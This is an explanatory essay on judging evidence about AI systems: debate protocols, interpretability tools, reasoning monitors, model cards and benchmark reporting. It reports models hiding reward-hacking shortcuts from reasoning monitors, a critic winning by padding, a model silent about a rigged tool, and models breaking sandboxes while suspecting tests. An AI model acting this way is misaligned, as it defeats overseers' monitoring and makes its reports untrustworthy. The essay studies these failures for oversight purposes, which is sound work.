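Debate can also fail when an argument has a flaw that nobody can locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a developer supports a safety claim with a 100-step argument in which every step must hold, but one is false. The critic suspects an error, but each step takes weeks to check and she has time for only ten. If she picks them at random, she has a 90% chance of missing the false one. The developer may not know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments.

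Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator, which acts as the critic, gives each of these a probability and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of the probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being true. Whichever step the prover picks will be true 99% of the time, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing by challenging it. But if the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails even though nobody has found a false step.

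Some sound arguments fail in the same way. If all 100 steps are true, an estimate of 99% for each is so close to correct that the prover can hardly win a challenge against it, yet the argument still ends up at 37%. An honest prover is sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. For software, that could mean many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them has little effect on the conclusion. The estimator's protection against false arguments does not depend on stability. These results are theorems about idealised debaters. The July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in the main theorem that came from a faulty definition of stability.

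A human critic can use the idea without the mathematics. When she can't find a flaw, she can write down how likely she thinks each step is to hold and ask the developer to strengthen the doubtful ones. Readers learn more from these estimates than from a statement that she found nothing wrong.

### When a bad explanation passes

A weak critic can be worse than none. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judges also did less checking of their own. In one of these pairings, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had reached by checking the solution itself fell from 82% to 31% when a critic took part. Human readers may also check a summary less carefully when they see a note that an expert has questioned it.

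A strong critic can still have a blind spot. The 1% miss rate for the expert's 20 questions assumed that each question was a fresh chance to hit one of the four results. Suppose instead there is one chance in ten that she has never heard of the kind of failure they reveal, in which case all her questions miss. The chance of missing all four is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.11

and no number of further questions will bring it below 10%. Two critics whose blind spots are unrelated could ask ten questions each and miss only about 4% of the time. If they trained in the same place and share the blind spot, the second critic adds nothing on that point.

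This problem is acute with AI critics because developers may be tempted to run one model many times. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before voting individually. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In these uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A developer can expect little from asking its own model to criticise a summary that the same model wrote.

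### When a good explanation fails

Rao's proof means that a determined critic can always find something wrong with a simplified explanation, but the error may not matter. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. The explanation of that model could be wrong only about combinations of measurements that no eye can produce. An objection based on one of these combinations should not count against the explanation unless the reader expects unusual inputs or somebody might create them deliberately. This is another reason to state the intended use before the questioning starts.

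An honest writer may also have no answer. If the critic asks how the agent behaves in Finnish and nobody has tested it, "we don't know" is the right reply, and a judge who treats it as a defeat will teach writers to bluff. The gap matters if a plausible answer would change the reader's choice. A company whose customers all write in English can ignore it, but one with customers who write in Finnish has to run the test or restrict what it uses the agent for.

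The critic may simply be more persuasive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 participants each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical debater may gain less.

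A critic can win a debate just by writing at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, so it was defeating correct solutions too. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, and the judge then stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic. But a short limit also makes subtle flaws harder to explain.

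It is safer for the judge to rule on each objection separately than to decide who won. The critic should have to name the claim she is attacking, say whether she is rebutting or undercutting it, and point to a record or test that someone else can check. For example, she could object that "Task 312 ran with the monitor switched off", which the judge can check in the log, but not that "the methodology raises serious concerns".

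## Summaries of what happens inside a model

A claim that a model "planned ahead" or "suspected a test" is harder to check than a claim that the monitor was off during Task 312, which a judge can check by opening a log. The record behind a claim about the model's internals consists of numbers. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector (a list of numbers), called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Someone has to translate these activations into words before a safety team or an auditor can use them, and every step of the translation can lose or distort information.

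### From a vector to a sentence

Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. A report might summarise what they found inside the model as "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas." *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld, discusses the experiment and describes the work that goes into such a summary.

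The researchers trained a substitute model to imitate Haiku using features, which are components that people could inspect. They labeled these features with terms such as "Texas". They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. It showed "Texas" becoming active before the model produced "Austin".

The substitute could already make the sentence wrong. Researchers accept a substitute if its outputs match the original's, but a different mechanism could produce the same outputs, as Rudin argued about the stand-in for COMPAS. The features can also depend on chance. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders, another source of features, can learn different ones if their training starts from different random numbers. Two teams could therefore use different features to describe the same model.

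A person or another model labels a feature by looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active and writing down what they have in common. A feature that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso could stand for Texas, for just those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Researchers usually test a label by checking whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text. If every southern city in that text is in Texas, the test cannot distinguish "Texas" from "large southern cities".

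Many methods read only one layer of the model, and the choice of layer can determine what they find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers. When the paper's tool read a layer just before the middle of the model, its descriptions mentioned the scoring program. When it read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the scoring program. An auditor who had only the later layer would have missed the reason for these habits.

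The researchers also choose which prompts to analyse. Each attribution graph takes a lot of human effort, so they make few. Biderman and colleagues observe that most such work studies a single model, often a single saved version of it. The Dallas graph covers one question, so a reader who takes it as a general account of how Haiku answers geography questions is overgeneralising.

A further experiment makes the Dallas sentence credible. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature while Haiku was answering and put a California feature in its place, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Because this answer came from Haiku itself, the researchers were no longer relying only on the substitute's behaviour. The check is not fully independent, since the features they swapped still belonged to the substitute, but if the graph had been wrong about the route to the answer, the swap would probably have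 done something else, or nothing.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A safety team cannot run such an experiment for every prompt it cares about. Natural language autoencoders are much quicker to use because they turn an activation directly into English. They were among the tools that did not help in the CHIVE tests, but they have helped find real problems elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one in four steps.

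1. They run the model on a text and copy the activation *h* at one layer and one token.
2. A verbalizer, which is a copy of the model, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
3. A reconstructor, a shortened copy of the model, reads only *z* and produces a vector *ĥ*, its best guess at the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*.

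The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the two vectors:

*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

variance explained = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

An autoencoder's reconstruction scores 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give. It does not mean that 70% of the description is true or that the description covers 70% of what the model was doing.

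The formula does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and later penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The fluent English comes from this training, so it is not a sign that the descriptions are accurate.

### Russian replies and a rhyming mouse

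While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. Descriptions of what was happening inside the model referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't trigger the switch. In transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also referred to the new language early.

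This pattern made the researchers suspect that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. They looked for training examples that could teach this and found some with the prompt translated into English and the reply still in the original language. This is good evidence for the method, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Retraining the model without those examples would test the explanation more directly.

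In the poetry experiment, researchers tested a description by changing it. Earlier research had found that Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model finished the couplet with "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

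The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This worked roughly half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

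The low success rate may be partly due to the choice of layer. Replacing the activation with one made from the edited description consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers knew which layer held the plan, but had no effect in Opus.

Adding a "mouse" vector could simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a note in its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention any number.

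However, small changes to the prompt greatly affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the result did not seem to replicate in the public version of the model. A summary that presented the result as typical of Opus 4.6 would be misleading.

### Why the descriptions are not transcripts

Most of the claims in these descriptions do not match the text the model was reading. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. One AI judge saw only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. It was right 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Another judge, which also saw the text, checked each claim in the description separately and found that 76% to 93% were contradicted or unsupported by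 the text.

Both results can be true because the false claims are usually close to the passage's subject. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The description correctly refers to a person's "actual full name", but then invents three different names. A reader could learn from the description what the passage was about, but any name they quoted from it would be wrong.

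The 76% to 93% range covers only claims about the text, which can differ in accuracy from claims about the model's reasoning. The word "rabbit" in the poetry descriptions would probably count as unsupported, since it appears nowhere in the prompt, but it was the most informative word there. Claims about reasoning can't be assumed to be more reliable, because nobody has measured their error rate. There is usually nothing to compare them with.

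Invented details may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a 2002 awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbalizer might supply a plausible but wrong date or host. It might instead write only that "an award ceremony was held", which is less impressive but safer to quote.

Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean fewer false claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found that the rate stayed roughly constant in theirs.

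### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. In their example, a description first links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the activation is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part is meant to explain what the activation does. Removing it, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the change in wording moved the reconstructed vector. A description can therefore score well even if its explanation is wrong.

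Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld argue that this evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the reward experiment shows only that the activation affects the choice of number. The activation could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

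The score still has some value despite their argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true, and all the claims were about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions cautiously. They look for recurring themes, because a claim is more often right when it is general or recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They then check these themes with another method, as they did with the training data. Their approach is more modest than Anthropic's announcement, which described turning Claude's thoughts into text.

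Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are hardest to find where people need them most. If a model hides a goal or recognises a test without mentioning it, there may be no independent record of either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test. It also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

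Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so if one description in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged wrongly. The method can also miss cases. In one evaluation, the descriptions revealed the model's suspicion of a test less often than its own writing did, because the 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long answer.

The researchers could not observe the model's belief, but they could change conditions that should affect it. More realistic prompts tended to lower the number of flags. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the number, and steering it away lowered it. This is evidence that the descriptions track something connected with testing, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief. Either way, a safety team has good reason to distrust the affected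 evaluations, but it should not report the percentage as how often the model "knew" it was being tested.

Šekrst and Geld suggest reusing the method from the poetry experiment for testable claims. An analyst edits the explanatory half of a description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the vector does not change, the score is not evidence for that half. If it does change, the analyst can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Until then, the claim should be labelled a "hypothesis".

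### Running the method on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and recommends a similar check for AI. The analyst builds a network with the same structure as the real one but with random parameters, then runs the same method on it. The random network has learned nothing, so anything the method finds in it cannot be the result of learning.

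Several popular methods fail this check. In one demonstration, a simple classifier learned to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a random network. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a classifier can learn which vectors go with "awful". The activations therefore contain information about sentiment even though the network has not worked out the sentiment itself.

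The choice of baseline can change how impressive a result looks. Suppose a classifier detects sentiment in a trained model with 80% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. A summary might attribute the whole 30-point difference to training. But if the same classifier reaches 72% on a network with random weights, training accounts for only 8 of those points.

The check can take little work. An analyst can often randomise one part of the network or shuffle the labels instead of building a new network, and 20 random versions are enough for a basic test. If the real network beats all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

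In a related check on natural language autoencoders, Lek and colleagues gave the judge the description of a similar but different text. For example, Alice might lend Bob a book in one text, while Bob lends Alice a book in the other. The judge typically assigned the correct answer 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right description as with the wrong description. The descriptions therefore contain details of the particular text as well as its general topic.

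Such checks are only a minimum standard. The graph of the Dallas question could outperform any random network and still have the wrong label on its main feature, so the Sacramento experiment was necessary.

### A model's written reasoning is a summary too

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better treated as another simplified explanation, written by the system it describes, although readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached the answer. Šekrst and Geld review experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so it could not have depended on those steps. In other experiments, a biased hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the hint never appeared in the reasoning.

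Training can make this worse, as Google found when it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task) to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this case to illustrate why the company does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google published them in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

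During the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A one-line summary such as "Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% during training" would mislead most readers into concluding that the model was cheating far less.

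Suppose the model initially took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% is based on a count of words, which can fall because a model mentions a shortcut once instead of three times. The one-line summary therefore overstates the change it describes and omits the rise in hidden shortcuts.

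The omission matters most to a safety team that monitors a model by reading its reasoning. A perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught 89% of the shortcuts at the start but only 64% at the end. The summary would encourage the team to trust its monitor more, even though the monitor was becoming less reliable.

Google also had evidence about the cause, since the model's references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where its reasoning was hidden from the penalty. A useful summary would be: "The model mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them and hid a larger share."

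### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a draft report on Opus 4.6 contains this sentence:

"Interpretability research shows that the model deceives users about what its tools return."

In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked a model to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

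The descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model answered. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

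The evidence is therefore strong for what the model did, fairly good for where its answer came from and weak for any intention. "Deceives" rests entirely on the weak part, and "users" and "tools" turn one rigged test into a general habit. The evidence supports this sentence instead:

When a rigged tool returned a wrong sum, the model gave an answer it had apparently worked out beforehand and did not mention the discrepancy. We do not know whether it meant to mislead.

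The word "apparently" could be removed if the researchers suppressed the early answer and the model then reported 492. A laboratory that wants to use the model to report test results can check the model's reports against the tool's log without waiting for that experiment. This check will show any mismatch, whatever its cause.

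## Model cards and system cards

Most people who choose an AI model never see its activations or tool logs, so they rely on the developer's card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format as a one- to two-page record with nine sections on topics such as intended uses, test data and results. They wanted each card to name unsuitable uses and to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups.

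"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting results for combinations of groups, such as Black women, as well as for each group separately. A 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why. The court reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs. A model card with one error rate for women and another for Black people could similarly hide a higher error rate for Black women.

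Cards from the leading developers have since become very long. The card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had 6 pages of assessment, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions (2026). For *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take over two hours to read.

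Other developers write very little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a card, though only 75% had anything specific on safety. In the safety sections, developers often warned that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone had tested this. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its card was.

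### Judging a score of 100%

Readers of a long card usually take away a few headline figures. For example, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 test. Before relying on such a figure, a reader should find out what the test measured, what setup was used, how many tries the model had, what to compare the score with, and who ran it.

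ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The score compares how efficiently a model and human testers complete them, but 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games have fixed rules and don't reflect how open-ended the real world is. The score is therefore of little use to a manager who wants to know whether the model can do her company's accounts.

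The 100% also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. An alternative harness uses OpenAI features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the alternative harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

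ARC Prize published more detail on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, including these results for four of the six levels of reasoning effort it tested.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported only the 99.9% score. This was the best of six scores with OpenAI's features, but that hardly matters because the other five were within about three points of it. In the standard setup, however, the effort level changed the score by 45 points. Low effort also cost more in that setup, about $38,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000 for maximum effort, so a buyer who lowered the effort to save money could have paid more for a worse result.

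OpenAI has a reasonable case for its own setup. The standard harness it examined in July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. When OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its setup, because a common interface allows developers to be compared like for like. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

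The 100% is therefore the relevant score for a company that will use GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's recommended settings. The 70.3% is a better guide for a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning between steps, and for anyone comparing developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing this with Astra's 100% would put Astra far ahead, although Fable did better under the same conditions.

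Corrections can oversimplify too. The 99.9% score required both the harness and a better model, but The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, suggests that the model contributed nothing. With similar features, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games.

Even the scoring software can change a model's score. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same set of a model's answers to mathematics problems twice, using different rules for picking the final answer out of the text. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

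Readers of the ARC-AGI-3 result have figures from the organisation that designed the test, but readers usually have figures from only one party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported on 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. In the 181 cases where it could compare scores from several organisations, just over half differed by more than 5%.

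### One try, every try or any try

A model that succeeds on 80% of tries could accurately be given three different scores. If the tries are independent, it succeeds five times in a row 33% of the time, and at least once in five tries more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who checks each answer before using it needs the 80% figure. A company that runs a task unattended every weekday, and needs it to go right all week, needs the 33% figure. A safety team that wants to know whether a criminal could get the model to do something dangerous needs the 99.9% figure, because the criminal can keep trying.

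Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The drop means that they answered many questions correctly only some of the time or only in some wordings.

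Allowing several attempts can change a safety result even more. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Zach Stein-Perlman gives this example in his June 2025 critique for AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

The meaning of a zero score also depends on the number of cases tested. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% without its production safeguards. Zero out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero out of 1,000 with up to about 0.3% (both at 95% confidence). A buyer would also want to know whether Astra, like Sol, ran without safeguards. If it ran with them, the comparison would not show how much of the improvement came from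 the model.

### When a card reports no difference

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed model's card may describe the loss of quality as "negligible", but a customer about to switch to it needs to know how large a loss the developer's tests could have missed.

Suppose the original and the compressed model are equally good, and each answers 90% of questions correctly. If they answer different random sets of *n* questions, their scores will differ by chance, and 95% of the time the gap will be no larger than

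1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / *n*)

With 500 questions, this is 3.7 percentage points. If both models answer the same questions, what matters is the share *d* on which one is right and the other wrong:

1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

If they disagree in this way on 6% of the questions, the gap will usually be no larger than 2.1 points. Using the same questions makes the test much more precise, because an unusually hard set affects both models.

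A developer that finds no significant difference on 500 questions has not shown that the models are equivalent, because the test could easily miss a real loss of a point or two. To show equivalence, the developer must state the largest difference it would accept, called the margin, and test whether the true difference lies within it. Singh's formula gives 928 questions for a margin of 2 points and a disagreement rate of 6%. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 3,700. According to Singh, these numbers give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the models are equally accurate, but the chance is only about 60%. An 80% chance would require about 1,285 questions for the 2-point margin.

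Singh audited 17 claims of equivalence from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and excluded one that did not meet the audit's rules. None of the remaining 16 sources had stated a margin in advance. None had released the answers to individual questions on the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders could not repeat the paired comparison. Five reported too little for Singh to assess their claims.

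Singh could assess the other 11. With a margin of 2 points, 10 of them had tested enough questions by Singh's formula. The remaining one used 1,838 questions and needed about 2,010, but Singh had to estimate the disagreement rate behind that requirement from other models, and a slightly lower rate would have made 1,838 enough. The audit mainly found that readers could not check the claims, and Singh does not call any of them false.

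Two models with the same score can also behave differently. In a separate collection of 1,707 comparisons, Singh found 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of these, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, which involved an older model and only 198 questions, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

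This matters little to a customer who is choosing a model for the first time and cares only about overall accuracy. It matters more to a hospital that has already checked the original on its own cases, since some of the cases that worked may now fail. The hospital would be better served by an entry such as this one:

On the same 1,000 questions, the compressed model lost 31 correct answers and gained 29. We decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 2 points. The true difference is probably between a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 1.1.

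### From a test score to a claim of safety

A test that wrongly shows no difference between models can hide a growing danger. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a test in which models had to troubleshoot virology experiments. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% when they had to choose one answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have missed the improvement.

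*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with a reporting checklist called STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria compared, each of 16 was at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified a result that would have overturned its conclusion.

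Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes how developers draw conclusions from test scores. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, but OpenAI did not explain why this fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous in this respect and reported its scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with people's scores. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

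The developers may still have been right. A model that answers laboratory questions better than a virologist might give little practical help to someone who has no laboratory and has never grown a virus. But a developer that relies on this argument has to write it down so that critics can ask what evidence supports it. Otherwise, readers see an alarming score next to a reassuring conclusion and have to guess how the two fit together.

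Low scores don't establish safety if the testers did not try hard enough. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta reported that its model scored low on some hacking tests, but other researchers reran them with a better method and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

Developers sometimes change how they interpret a test without telling readers. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 described one biology test as no longer valid for ruling out dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman notes that the Claude 4 report didn't mention this and placed the new models below the threshold. A reader who saw only the later report would not know that Anthropic had recently dismissed the same kind of evidence.

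Later documents cover more topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 described attacks on the model by several outside organisations, and that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 included studies of the model's internals and of reward hacking. Developers also publish some unfavourable results. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests OpenAI's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

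Repeating a developer's tests remains difficult. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside party had reported a model's result on the same test. They checked whether the reports gave basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer. The outside parties had supplied 16.6% of this information and the developers none of it.

### Reasons for withholding details

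Developers have good reasons for some omissions. Publishing a sample question about biological weapons could be dangerous, and future models may train on published questions, which would make their scores on those questions meaningless. Mamirov and colleagues add that documentation takes time and staff, and disclosing details of training methods and data can help competitors.

These reasons justify different omissions. Reed and colleagues think that developers can usually publish one example, with the sensitive parts removed, without spoiling a private test. STREAM still gives developers credit for information they withhold for security reasons if an outside party confirms it. Commercial secrecy might justify withholding details about training data, but not the number of test questions.

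None of these reasons explains why developers leave out the result that would have changed their minds. A developer could write "We would have added stronger safeguards if the model had scored above 60%" without revealing any test questions or trade secrets. The statement would make it harder for the developer to explain away a score of 62% afterwards.

### When the model suspects a test

In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from the rest of the computer. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

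UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the same model and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This does not mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. But it makes the 3.1% figure weaker evidence, just as the monitored agent's suspicions did for its 500 clean results.

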